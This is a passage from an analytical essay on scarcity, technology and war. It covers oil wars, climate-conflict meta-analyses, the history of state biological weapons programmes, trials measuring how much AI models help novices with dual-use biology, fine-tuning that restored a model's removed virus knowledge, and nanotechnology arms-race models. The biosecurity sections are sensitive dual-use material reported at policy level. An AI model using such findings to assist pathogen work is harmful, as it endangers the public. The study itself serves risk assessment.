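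Japan is the hardest case for Meierding's argument. In the winter of 1941–42 it invaded the Dutch East Indies, largely for oil, and attacked the United States as part of the same plan. She calls this an oil campaign because Japan was already fighting in China. But the decision brought new countries into the war and vastly increased the killing, so Colgan has good reason to think the label understates the importance of oil. On the other hand, the war in China began before the oil shortage, which arose when the United States cut off Japan's supply in the summer of 1941 in response to its earlier conquests.

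This sequence fits an argument by Rosemary Kelanic, whose book the same reviewers discussed. In peacetime, a country that loses one oil supplier can usually buy from another, though it may pay more. In wartime, it may be unable to get oil at any price, and without oil its ships and aircraft can't move. If Kelanic is right, scarcity is most dangerous to countries that are at war or expect to be, and it does more to spread and prolong wars than to start them.

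### What the climate studies measure

Wars between states are too rare to support precise statistics, but civil wars, riots and assaults are common. Researchers can compare how often they occur with the weather, which governments do not control. *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict* (Hsiang, Burke and Miguel, 2013) collected 60 studies covering places on every inhabited continent and periods back to 10,000 BC.

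They accepted only studies that compared a population with itself at different times. Norway and Nigeria differ in history, wealth and politics as well as climate, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of heat. Comparing Nigeria in a hot year with Nigeria in a cool year is much more informative. They also rejected results that held income constant. If heat ruins harvests and poor harvests lead to fighting, holding income constant removes much of the effect of heat.

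Hsiang and colleagues' median estimate was that each standard deviation of change towards hotter weather or more extreme rainfall raised violence between individuals by 4 per cent and conflict between groups by 14 per cent. A country with a 5 per cent chance of civil conflict in an ordinary year would have a chance of about 5.7 per cent in a year one standard deviation hotter. The researchers expected the inhabited world to warm by two to four standard deviations by 2050. Multiplying the 14 per cent rise by this warming gives 28 to 56 per cent more conflict between groups, but this assumes that people respond to a lasting change as they do to a single hot year.

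In 2014, Halvard Buhaug and many co-authors objected that Hsiang, Burke and Miguel had chosen estimates poorly in their meta-analysis of climate and conflict and combined studies that did not belong together. Buhaug's group did its own version of the analysis and got mixed and inconclusive results. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel replied in *Reconciling Climate-Conflict Meta-Analyses* (2014) that the charge of bias was false and that their critics had misclassified studies and made coding errors. They said their original result held after they corrected these mistakes.

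The estimates have shrunk since then. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel's *Climate and Conflict* (2014) put the effect at 2.4 per cent for individuals and 11.3 per cent for groups. An update ten years later, *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict*, confirms the link but finds smaller average effects. Its sample is far larger, with 80 studies according to *Climate change and conflict*, the researchers' own column in World Commerce Review. One possible explanation for the decline is that the most striking results were published first.

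Buhaug and Burke later joined a panel that tried to settle the dispute, according to the blog New Security Beat. For *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (Mach, Kraan and colleagues, 2019), facilitators interviewed eleven experts for six to eight hours each and then brought them together for two days. The experts' best estimates of the share of conflict risk that climate had influenced over the past century ranged from 3 to 20 per cent. They ranked poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence as far more important. They put the chance that further warming would substantially increase the risk at 13 per cent for about 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures and 26 per cent for about 4°C, though individual answers for 4°C ranged from 10 to 50 per cent.

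The panel's experts thought that climate was most likely to affect conflict through economic shocks and people's dependence on natural resources, but that neither had much influence on conflict overall. They also thought that shortage could either set groups against each other or push them to agree on fair shares. Shortage could make fighting harder too, because hungry people may have no time to fight and an armed group may be unable to feed itself.

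This evidence bears only indirectly on wars over resources. Heat can provoke an assault without making anything scarce, so the effect on violence between individuals may have little to do with shortage. The panel considered only armed conflict within countries. A drought that makes a rebellion somewhat more likely does not give any government a reason to invade its neighbour, let alone with a newly invented weapon.

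### How technology ends shortages and starts new ones

Rees sees new technology as the way out of shortage. In his preface to the book by Beard and colleagues, he adds that nations cannot overcome shortages of food, water and natural resources by acting alone. If he is right about technology, halting research would make shortages harder to overcome, a drawback that is easy to miss in Joy's proposal to give up dangerous lines of work.

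The nitrates of the Atacama show how technology can remove a reason to fight. In 1913 a German factory at Oppau began to make ammonia from the nitrogen in the air, using a process developed by Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch. Farmers and armies no longer needed nitrate from Chile, whose nitrate industry collapsed between the world wars, and no state has since gone to war for the deposits. In terms of the model, a good substitute raises the elasticity of demand, because buyers can switch when the price goes up. Once the elasticity is above 1, further depletion weakens the motive to fight over the resource.

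But the chemistry of the 1840s had made the desert worth fighting over. Gubrud fears that nanotechnology could have a similar effect if it opens up resources that nobody can exploit now. Abundance does not always weaken the motive to fight, since in the model a buyer with elastic demand has the strongest motive to invade when the stock is large.

More efficient technology does not always reduce the demand for materials. Suppose an improvement doubles the computation each chip can do and so halves the cost of a calculation. If the elasticity of demand for computation is 0.5, people do about 41 per cent more calculations and need 29 per cent fewer chips. If it is 1.5, they do nearly three times as many calculations and need 41 per cent more chips. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed this effect in 1865, when better steam engines were increasing Britain's consumption of coal.

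Even when a shortage ends, military policy may not change. Hydraulic fracturing, which releases oil from shale rock, made the United States the world's largest producer of crude oil again in 2018. In the roundtable edited by Karam, Ashford notes that about 80,000 American service members were still in the Middle East in January 2020. The United States had promised to defend the Persian Gulf by force in 1980, when its allies depended heavily on the Gulf's oil. By 2020 China was importing far more of that oil than Western countries were.

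AI has created shortages of its own. Since late 2025, memory chip makers have moved production towards the fast memory used in AI data centres, which has left less for phones and computers and raised prices. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total, and that they would use more than twice as much by 2030. New data centres often wait years for a connection to the grid. The industry also depends on minerals that few countries process. China refines around nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals needed for strong magnets. When China began to require export licences for seven of them in April 2025, some carmakers abroad had to pause production.

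These shortages differ in how much they could tempt a government to invade. Countries trade little electricity over long distances, so companies and households mostly compete for it within their own country. High chip prices eventually lead factories to make more chips, but nobody can make another oil field. Rare earths are cheap compared with the goods that contain them, and their world market is a small fraction of the oil market. A country that lost its supply could suffer badly, but one that captured the mines would gain little money. Ashford similarly distinguishes between countries that fear high oil prices and countries that fear getting no oil.

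People worry most about Taiwan, which produces most of the world's most advanced chips and which China claims as its territory. The obstacles Meierding describes apply even more strongly to chip factories than to oil wells. Fighting could ruin the equipment, and a conqueror would still need the engineers, imported chemicals and Dutch lithography machines, which print the circuits. In the model, a buyer with inelastic demand goes to war only if it can capture more than a certain share of the prize, and an invader of Taiwan would probably capture only a small share. China's claim is also much older than the chip industry. A government might still destroy factories to deprive a rival of them. The model does not include this motive because its invader wants to use what it captures.

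### Whether scarcity brings weapons forward

For the early phase of a new technology, the most important claim is that scarcity leads armed forces to use it sooner, but this claim has the least research behind it. Turchin and colleagues did not test it, and in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the country buying the resource can spend more on arms but cannot invent new ones. A proper test would compare how quickly armed forces used new technologies that appeared in times of shortage with how quickly they used those that appeared in times of plenty.

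The Haber-Bosch process is a clear example of scarcity hurrying a new technology into war. When the First World War began, the British navy cut Germany off from the Chilean nitrate it needed to make explosives. BASF's Oppau factory had been using the process to make fertiliser for less than a year. By 1915 the company was also turning ammonia into nitric acid for explosives, and without that acid Germany could hardly have fought until 1918.

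American synthetic rubber followed a similar course in the Second World War. Japan's conquests in South-East Asia cut off about nine-tenths of the natural rubber supply, and by 1944 the United States had built a large synthetic rubber industry almost from nothing. The military used the new rubber early, mainly in tyres, but it did not lead to a new weapon. Both governments were already at war when they ran short, so neither episode supports the idea that peacetime scarcity leads states to attack with new technology.

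Scarcity can also delay the development of weapons, as Joy thought it had with nuclear weapons. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviet Union to need as long as twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it lacked good uranium ore. Soviet geologists and prisoners found and mined enough for a test within four years of Hiroshima. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to use scarcity by restricting sales of advanced chips to China, partly to slow its military use of AI. The restriction will lengthen the American lead if it works, but it also gives China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. A faster Chinese advance could later produce a shift in power that makes preventive war attractive.

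## Bioengineering weapons programmes and why they were hardly used

Japan made the only large-scale germ attacks on people in modern war, and shortage may have played a part. At a Soviet trial in Khabarovsk in 1949, a former Japanese officer testified that General Shiro Ishii, who ran Japan's biological weapons unit, had argued that a country short of metal ores must find new kinds of weapon. This is weak evidence, since the Soviet court wanted to discredit Japan and Ishii was probably trying to win money for his unit. Fear of rivals explains other countries' programmes better than shortage does.

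Armies were also slow to use biology. They took up railways, dynamite, radio and aeroplanes within about twenty years, but German agents first tried to infect livestock during the First World War, some forty years after Koch's work on anthrax. Sugar cubes kept in a Norwegian museum since 1917 later confirmed one of these plots.

### Seven wartime programmes and one user

According to the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), every major combatant in the Second World War had some kind of biological weapons programme. The report names the United States, Britain, Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Germany and Japan. Japan is the only one that historians have shown to have used biological weapons in large-scale attacks on people.

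The Japanese army ran its programme from occupied Manchuria and disguised it as a department for preventing epidemics and supplying water. It attacked about eleven Chinese cities with plague. At least 700 people reportedly died of plague alone, and the full toll may have been much higher. It also killed about 3,000 prisoners in experiments, by common estimates. After the war, American officials granted the programme's head, Shiro Ishii, immunity from prosecution in exchange for his data, which went to Camp Detrick in Maryland, the centre of the American programme.

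The United States had begun that programme in 1942, partly because it feared that Germany was ahead. The Americans had overestimated Germany's programme, which turned out to be small, as they also overestimated its atomic bomb project. By the end of the war about 3,400 people worked at Detrick, some of them on defence. The National Research Council gives a peak of 3,900 for the whole programme, across four sites.

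The Allies did not use biological weapons in the Second World War partly because of timing. Britain ordered a large number of biological bombs in 1944, and the American factory that was to fill them was ready by the following summer, when the war ended. The army later leased the plant to a company that made antibiotics.

During the Cold War the Americans built a new factory and prepared for attacks on Soviet cities. Meselson recounts that they secretly released harmless particles 173 times over Minneapolis, St Louis and Winnipeg, chosen because they resembled the targets. Official policy was to deter a biological attack and to retaliate if deterrence failed, and the United States never used the weapons.

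### Why Nixon gave the weapons up

When Richard Nixon became president in 1969, no senior official had reviewed the programme for fifteen years. He told each department concerned to set out the case for and against several options, from keeping the weapons to abolishing them. In November he renounced biological weapons without asking any other country to do the same, and three months later he added toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

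American tests had shown that the weapons could kill over large areas, though with considerable uncertainty, and the government expected no reliable defence against them, so the reviewers did not conclude that they were useless. The problem was that other countries could copy the technology far more cheaply than they could build nuclear weapons.

Suppose that only five governments can afford nuclear weapons, and that thirty others learn from American research how to threaten a city at a small fraction of the cost. The United States has paid to move down the learning curve but gains almost nothing, because it can already destroy any enemy. The thirty governments gain a power they never had, and some of them will be hostile.

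Nixon also had less strategic reasons for renouncing germ weapons. Doing so let him respond to protesters at home and governments abroad who were attacking American conduct in Vietnam, without giving up the tear gas and herbicides they objected to. He also had nuclear weapons to fall back on. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Meselson gives the fullest account of the reasoning, but he was not a neutral observer. He had sent papers arguing for abolition to Henry Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague and Nixon's national security adviser. The National Research Council, however, gives much the same reasons.

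The same reasoning could lead a country without nuclear weapons to the opposite conclusion. Biological weapons were cheap, which made them a bad bargain for the United States but attractive to weaker states. In 2004, official American statements still listed at least a dozen countries thought to have them or to be seeking them.

### The treaty and the Soviet programme

Nixon's decision cleared the way for the Biological Weapons Convention, the first worldwide treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. It opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban depends on purpose because a vaccine laboratory may hold the same organisms as a weapons laboratory. The treaty has 189 member states (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*), up from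 143 when Meselson spoke in 2000. It has no inspectors and no automatic penalties.

The Soviet Union co-sponsored the treaty but broke it. Its army had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and in the early 1970s the government added Biopreparat, a secret network that posed as a civilian organisation. By the early 1990s the programme involved more than 60,000 people, about fifteen times as many as the American programme at its wartime peak. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed and ordered it closed, but foreigners have never inspected some of the military sites.

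Former Soviet officials have said that they took the American renunciation for a hoax. They knew how large the American programme had been, and American scientists led the world in molecular biology, so a secret successor seemed plausible. Defensive research continued at Detrick, and from outside it would have looked much like weapons research. In 1975 Senate investigators found that the CIA had kept a small store of toxin against Nixon's orders. Raymond Garthoff, an American historian and former diplomat, wrote that the FBI had fed Soviet intelligence false reports of a continuing programme.

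In Fearon's terms, this is a problem of private information. A government that meant to cheat would have made the same announcement as an honest one, so the announcement alone was little evidence of a government's intentions. Inspections might have helped, but the Soviet Union had long resisted them.

The hoax story also suits the people who tell it, because it makes breaking the treaty look like a precaution. It doesn't explain everything. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, had persuaded Soviet leaders that the new molecular biology had military promise, and a secret monopoly would have been more valuable if the rival had sincerely disarmed.

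The only known mass deaths caused by the Soviet programme were accidental. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat until 1992.

### Testing the explanations for rare use

Meselson argues that for decades armies could have used disease as a weapon but, apart from Japan's, apparently did not. The German sabotage of livestock is a minor exception. Secrecy is a bigger problem for his argument, because a small attack can look like a natural outbreak, so the known cases are a minimum. But some accusations also appear to have been false. China and North Korea accused the United States of germ warfare in 1952, and documents from Soviet archives suggest that officials fabricated the evidence. In the 1980s Meselson helped to discredit an American claim that Soviet allies were spreading toxins in Laos and Cambodia.

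Meselson puts much weight on abhorrence, observing that people have admired and even venerated weapons that cut or blast but have generally shunned poison and disease. This helps to explain why governments hid their programmes and why Nixon gained politically by ending his. But abhorrence did not stop seven governments from starting programmes, and it did not save the European states' 1899 ban on poison gas, which broke down within a year of the outbreak of war in 1914.

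The unreliability of biological weapons explains why they were rarely used on the battlefield better than it explains why they were rarely used against cities. A commander wants an effect at a known place and time, but disease acts slowly and may infect the attacker. More than 1,700 Japanese soldiers reportedly died in 1942 after moving into an area that their own side had contaminated. A government that wanted to terrorise cities might accept that uncertainty, and American planners in the 1950s evidently thought they could.

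Fear of retaliation best explains the choice of victims. Japan attacked China, which could not retaliate in kind. Most later uses of gas on Meselson's list follow the same pattern, including those in Ethiopia, in Yemen and against Kurdish towns. Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran and the Kurds in the 1980s, and by January 1991 it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. It did not use them against the American-led coalition, which had nuclear weapons and had threatened severe consequences. Saddam Hussein may have had other reasons for holding back, and his weapons might not have worked well.

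Fear of retaliation cannot explain why the United States did not use biological weapons in Korea and Vietnam, where its enemies had none, though they had powerful allies. The simplest explanation may be that American forces already had bombers and napalm, which they understood and which worked faster. Biological weapons are slow and unpredictable, so a state with plenty of other weapons has little use for them.

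None of this restrains a small group that has no territory to lose and no scruples about killing civilians. A lack of craft knowledge seems to have stopped such groups. This is the skill people acquire through practice and from colleagues and cannot easily get from a text. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and it tried repeatedly to use biological weapons in the early 1990s, but nobody is known to have died from these attempts. The cult turned to nerve gas, which killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

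A year after Meselson argued that fears of bioterrorism went beyond what the record supported, someone posted anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's defensive laboratory at Detrick, who died before prosecutors could charge him. A review panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not conclusive. If the FBI was right, the attack supports the explanation that biological weapons are rarely used because few people have the skill to make them, since Ivins was one of those few.

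States mostly refrained from using biological weapons because they risked retaliation, the weapons were unreliable and better alternatives existed. Small groups that tried to use them failed mostly because they lacked the necessary hands-on skill. Abhorrence probably strengthens the other restraints on states, but its separate effect is hard to see in the historical record.

### What genetic engineering changed

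A biological weapons programme can start without genetic engineering. The Japanese programme ended in 1945 and the American one in 1969, before genetic engineering began in 1972. Both used only naturally occurring organisms, and most of their effort went into the organisation, facilities and trained staff that any such programme needs. The Soviet army had worked on biological weapons for about half a century before molecular biology became part of the plan. Beginners have failed at an earlier stage of the work than the one new gene technology would help with, which is a reason to doubt that it will be the main thing that lets a beginner succeed.

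The early phase looks different if it is dated from 1972. Within a couple of years, Soviet leaders were funding military uses of the new biology, long before the first genetically engineered medicine, human insulin, reached patients in 1982. This order fits the strong claim. But more than fifty years after 1972, hospitals use genetically engineered drugs every day, and there is still no confirmed case of an army using a genetically engineered weapon.

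In 2004 the National Research Council judged that biological weapons had become considerably easier to acquire than in the 1940s and 1950s, because methods, equipment and trained people had spread around the world. It also thought it futile to try to lock up the materials, as governments do with nuclear ones. The absence of a major attack in the two decades since does not disprove this, because restraints can weaken for years before anyone tests them.

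### Whether AI supplies the missing skill

If a lack of craft knowledge is the main obstacle for small groups, an AI system that could teach it would remove that obstacle. Researchers therefore measure "uplift", which is how much better people perform with an AI model and the internet than with the internet alone. Most trials test planning or answering questions, and only a few take place in a laboratory.

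*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of the time. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on ordinary laboratory techniques that virologists also need. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 finished the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

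With only nine finishers in all, the trial could not have reliably detected even a doubling of success. However, AI users got at least slightly further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and a statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied success by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a harmful effect) to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Those with AI became less convinced of its value over the weeks, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

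The effect was much larger on computer-based work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so many novices were apparently not using them effectively.

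*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several of the other trials. OpenAI and Anthropic tested their own models in their trials.

| Year | Participants | Kind of work | AI and internet, against internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 biologists and students (OpenAI) | Written answers | Slight gain, not statistically significant |
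| 2024 | 30 experts (Anthropic) | Written answers | No significant gain |
| 2025 | Small groups (Anthropic) | Written plans | Scores 2.5 times as high with its best model |
| 2025 | 10 novices (Los Alamos National Laboratory) | Laboratory | Gain, but too few people to be sure |
| 2026 | 57 novices | Computer-based problems | 4.16 times as accurate |
| 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory, eight weeks | No significant gain in finishing the core tasks |
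| 2026 | 33 biologists with doctorates (Anthropic) | Written plans | Average score of 0.64, against 0.37 |

Gains in written work have grown as the models have improved, but laboratory gains have so far been small or uncertain. In Anthropic's 2026 trial of biologists, the judges did not consider even the best plan fully workable. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with experienced biologists. This is a serious gap, because people with some training can ask better questions and notice wrong answers, and would need less help than beginners to become dangerous. The two big trials of novices also used models from 2025, and newer models are considerably stronger.

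*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews this evidence and concludes that uplift is real but mostly limited to digital tasks. It also reports an opposing analysis, according to which the trials understate the danger because craft knowledge was never as big a barrier as people supposed.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, thinks the barrier to making biological weapons is higher than most people suppose. She told Semafor in 2023 that forecasters imagine technology developing smoothly and ignore "the challenges and the contingencies of the people using them". Her evidence comes from large programmes whose scientists struggled despite money and state support. It is less informative about how much a tool that can answer questions at every step would help, because those scientists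 never had one.

By July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) was describing an engineered pathogen as AI leaders' biggest private fear. Futurism's *Bug Tester* quotes a 2025 RAND report, which found that models released in 2024 "can meaningfully contribute to biological weapons development". The same article quotes Alex Sanderford, Anthropic's head of trust and safety policy, on the "enormous difference" between plausible text and what an attacker would need. Uplift in Anthropic's own trials nevertheless contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Sanderford's distinction is compatible with these findings if text is a small part of what an attacker needs, but the safeguards imply that Anthropic did not want to rely on that.

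The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as high if a repeat of the 153-person trial found a fivefold uplift. They evidently thought that causing an epidemic takes much more than laboratory skill. Doubling a small chance of a disaster on that scale would still greatly increase expected harm.

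### Designing proteins, genomes and laboratories

Other AI systems work directly on biological molecules. They are trained on proteins or DNA the way chatbots are trained on text, and they can predict what a molecule will do and propose new ones. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo designed proteins that attached to their targets 3 to 300 times as strongly as earlier designs. Chan and colleagues also report that Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose model, has designed working proteins on its own.

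Scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to compose whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes this as the first time generative AI had helped to compose a complete, functional genome. The scientists used a small, well-studied virus as the template, and a later analysis found that the working designs were similar to known relatives. No published study has shown AI designing a new, working human pathogen. A pathogen capable of causing a pandemic would need several difficult traits at once, and a new sequence may have none of them.

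The makers of Evo 2, one of the models used to design the phage genomes, left viruses known to infect people out of its training data. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the model further, though only to a modest level. In one survey, 61.5 per cent of the AI tools for biology classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source, so their makers can no longer withdraw them. A design on a computer is harmless until someone makes it, so companies that make DNA to order can also help prevent misuse. Many of them check orders against known hazards, but this is harder with novel AI designs.

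Robots could in time reduce the need for manual laboratory skill. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the GPT-5 model to an automated laboratory, which ran more than 36,000 experiments and cut the cost of producing a standard test protein from $698 to $422 a gram. According to Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, people still chose the goal, set the limits and improved some of the materials just as the biggest gain appeared. Very few people have access to such a laboratory, and its owner can see what they order. A well-funded state could build one, but a lack of craft knowledge has always held back other groups more than states.

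Defenders are using the same tools. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in support from OpenAI and Anthropic. A separate fund will pay for countermeasures against pathogens (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends partly on speed, because a vaccine must pass safety trials and reach millions of people, a delay that attackers don't face.

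### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands. Living things on Earth build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components. Chemists make some mirror-image molecules as possible medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Nobody has made a mirror organism, in which all these molecules would be reversed.

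In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells, wrote in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. They argued that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria and natural predators might be unable to control them, so an escape could be irreversible. They thought it would take at least a decade to make one. Critics reply that the danger is remote and largely theoretical, and the chemist Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules, has warned against restrictions that would halt useful research. Both sides want work on mirror-image drugs to continue, but they disagree about which steps between a single molecule and a living cell scientists should avoid.

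Mirror bacteria would be a poor weapon for any state, since they would threaten the country that released them as much as its enemy. The greater worries are an accident and the rare person who wants to cause a catastrophe. Scientists warned about mirror bacteria before anyone had made them, a much earlier stage of development than when the debate over nuclear or biological weapons began.

### The talks on verification

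When Meselson gave his lecture in 2000, diplomats in Geneva were negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections to the Convention. Some governments and pharmaceutical associations opposed random visits to laboratories. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would expose secrets without catching violators, and the negotiations collapsed.

The objection has some force, because inspectors can count missiles, but an illegal laboratory may contain nothing that a legal one lacks. Inspections could still clear an innocent country of suspicion, a second benefit that Meselson mentions and the Soviet case illustrates. Iraq is another example. It had destroyed its biological weapons before American and British leaders cited them as a reason to invade in 2003, but it could not convince those leaders that the weapons were gone.

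In 2022 the Convention's members set up a working group to consider verification and six other topics, including scientific advice and help for members that come under attack. Guthrie, who reports on the meetings for CBW Events, wrote that the group failed to adopt its final report in December 2025 and had to continue into 2026. By the end of August, delegates had agreed, at least provisionally, on 93.5 per cent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

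The figure overstates how close the Convention is to having inspectors. Delegates have settled almost all of the passage on verification, but the settled text only lists subjects that future discussions of verification might cover. Two new bodies would come sooner, one to review scientific developments and one to promote cooperation. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies controls on transfers as the most contested subject. Some countries want easier access to materials and expertise for peaceful purposes, and others insist on their right to refuse sales that might help a weapons programme.

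UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, has scheduled the last session for 7 to 11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement the process "risks imploding". A few delegates have begun to ask whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie's personal view, given in the August report for CBW Events, is that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 would be the obvious choice. That treaty would give governments a basis for investigating alleged attacks, but it bans only the use of biological weapons, so a secret programme like the Soviet one would not violate it.

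## Nanotechnology, the predicted arms race and the actual research

Fears about biological weapons draw on real programmes, whereas molecular manufacturing is still only a proposal. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", invisibly small machines that would build almost anything, including more assemblers, by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right position. He called this nanotechnology, but scientists working on fine particles, thin coatings and ever smaller transistors began using the word for their own research, so Drexler renamed his proposal molecular manufacturing.

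In *The Nanotechnology R(evolution)*, the physicist Charles Tahan (2006) described most nanotechnology as a continuation of materials science and electronics. The American government was spending heavily on the field at the time. He called Drexler's version "completely imaginary at this stage", and thought that only this version could cause drastic social and political upheaval. Military spending on better materials is therefore weak evidence that anyone is close to building Drexler's machines.

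### Drexler's warning

Drexler (2006) reissued his chapter "Engines of Destruction" in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the book's twentieth-anniversary edition. Much of the chapter is about what governments might do on purpose, though it is famous for the "gray goo" accident that Joy feared, in which artificial "bacteria" that could eat anything spread on the wind and reduce all life to dust within days.

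Drexler expected states to dominate the development of assemblers, because they have always used technology to extend their military power. Assemblers could copy themselves until they were abundant, perhaps within days, and then make existing weapons out of better materials. Engineers could also design new weapons before the first assembler worked, because they already understood the atoms it would use as parts. He called this "design-ahead". The American atomic arsenal took years to grow, but a state with assemblers and a stock of finished designs might go from a first working machine to a decisive force almost at once, leaving rivals very little time to adapt.

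Drexler also thought these machines would be more useful to an oppressive government than nuclear weapons, which can only blast things. Tiny devices could spy on a whole population or drug it. A state whose factories and armies ran themselves would no longer need its people, and he feared that a totalitarian one might kill them.

Drexler concluded that an oppressive state must not be allowed to take the lead, which is also an argument for racing. He made the case for racing openly in 2003, in an exchange of letters with Smalley that Baum (2003) introduced for a chemistry magazine in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler wrote that, in a competitive world, failing to develop molecular manufacturing would be "equivalent to unilateral disarmament", an argument that gave foreign officials who believed him the same reason to hurry.

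### How Gubrud's arms race would lead to war

In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Mark Gubrud (1997), then at the University of Maryland, wrote that no nanotechnology race had begun because nobody was close to success. He expected one to start once success seemed to need only about five more years of effort. Coming first would be very expensive and would probably give a country a lead of a few years at most. He thought governments would not pay for a second Manhattan Project without a frightening enemy, so several countries would most likely succeed at about the same time.

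An advanced assembler might copy itself in about fifteen minutes. A country could then build an arsenal in as little as a day and keep expanding it until materials or energy ran short. Early versions would be slower. Each generation of copies by which a country fell behind its rival would roughly halve its forces relative to the rival's.

An advantage of a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack. A country with slightly worse technology would therefore be tempted to start building first, in secret. A stronger rival that found out would be tempted to launch a preventive war before the weaker country caught up.

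The danger would be greatest where the two sides' forces mingled. Gubrud expected swarms of tiny sensors to find even the missile submarines that had discouraged a first strike in the Cold War. Rival machines would then fill the same seas and orbits, and whichever side attacked everywhere at once could do great damage before the other side's warning signals arrived, since no signal travels faster than light. Larger forces would make this worse, because a thousandfold rise in the number of machines in a given volume cuts the average distance between neighbours to about a tenth, and an attack takes correspondingly less time. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that growing armies eventually favour a defender who can cover a whole border, but the forces Gubrud described would have no border between them at sea.

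Gubrud also expected the powers to quarrel over resources. Molecular manufacturing would make it practical to mine and build on a large scale in the oceans, in Antarctica and in space, where ownership is unsettled. Local production would also replace much of world trade, removing a common interest in peace. He thought this was the issue most likely to divide even friendly democracies.

He argued that the fear that a rival might gain a decisive lead would be enough to drive the race, even if no country got far ahead. He doubted that one would, and thought that leaders of a democracy would probably recoil from attacking a large power without provocation.

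Nanotechnology's effect on nuclear deterrence is the hardest part to judge. Gubrud thought that deep shelters and huge numbers of cheap interceptors might let a country survive a limited nuclear attack. He also recognised that a threatened state could respond by building more warheads, possibly millions of them with the new factories. Nuclear retaliation would then remain terrible, and an advantage at sea might not tempt anyone to start a war. Gubrud compared the situation to the thirteen years between the first Soviet bomb and the Cuban missile crisis, when the superpowers came close to war but did not fight one.

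### How much a lead is worth

Most of Gubrud's argument depends on how fast production grows. If output doubles every T months, a country that is L months ahead produces 2^(L/T) times as much as its rival.

| Time for output to double | Advantage from a three-month lead | Lead needed for an eightfold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Limited only by materials and energy | 45 minutes |
| 1 month | 8 times | 3 months |
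| 14 months | 16 per cent | 3½ years |
| 5 years | 3.5 per cent | 15 years |

The third row roughly matches the growth of American aircraft production in the Second World War, from about 26,000 planes in 1941 to about 86,000 in 1943. Even at that exceptional pace, a rival three months behind would have been only slightly weaker, but with monthly doubling the same delay could decide a war.

The advantage would not last, because exponential growth eventually runs out of materials. Suppose each country starts with one unit, doubles its forces every month and can support about 1,000 units. The leading country reaches the limit after ten months, when its rival, three months behind, has 128. The rival draws level three months later. The leading country would know that its superiority was about to vanish, as American leaders knew in the late 1940s, but it would have weeks rather than years to decide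 what to do.

Existing weapons also make a lead in new ones matter less at first. If each side already has 1,000 comparable weapons, and the leader has added 128 while its rival has added 16, the leader is only 11 per cent stronger. Once the leader has added 8,000 and its rival 1,000, the leader is four and a half times as strong. A fast-growing technology can therefore look unimportant until shortly before it becomes decisive.

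### Whether anyone could build it

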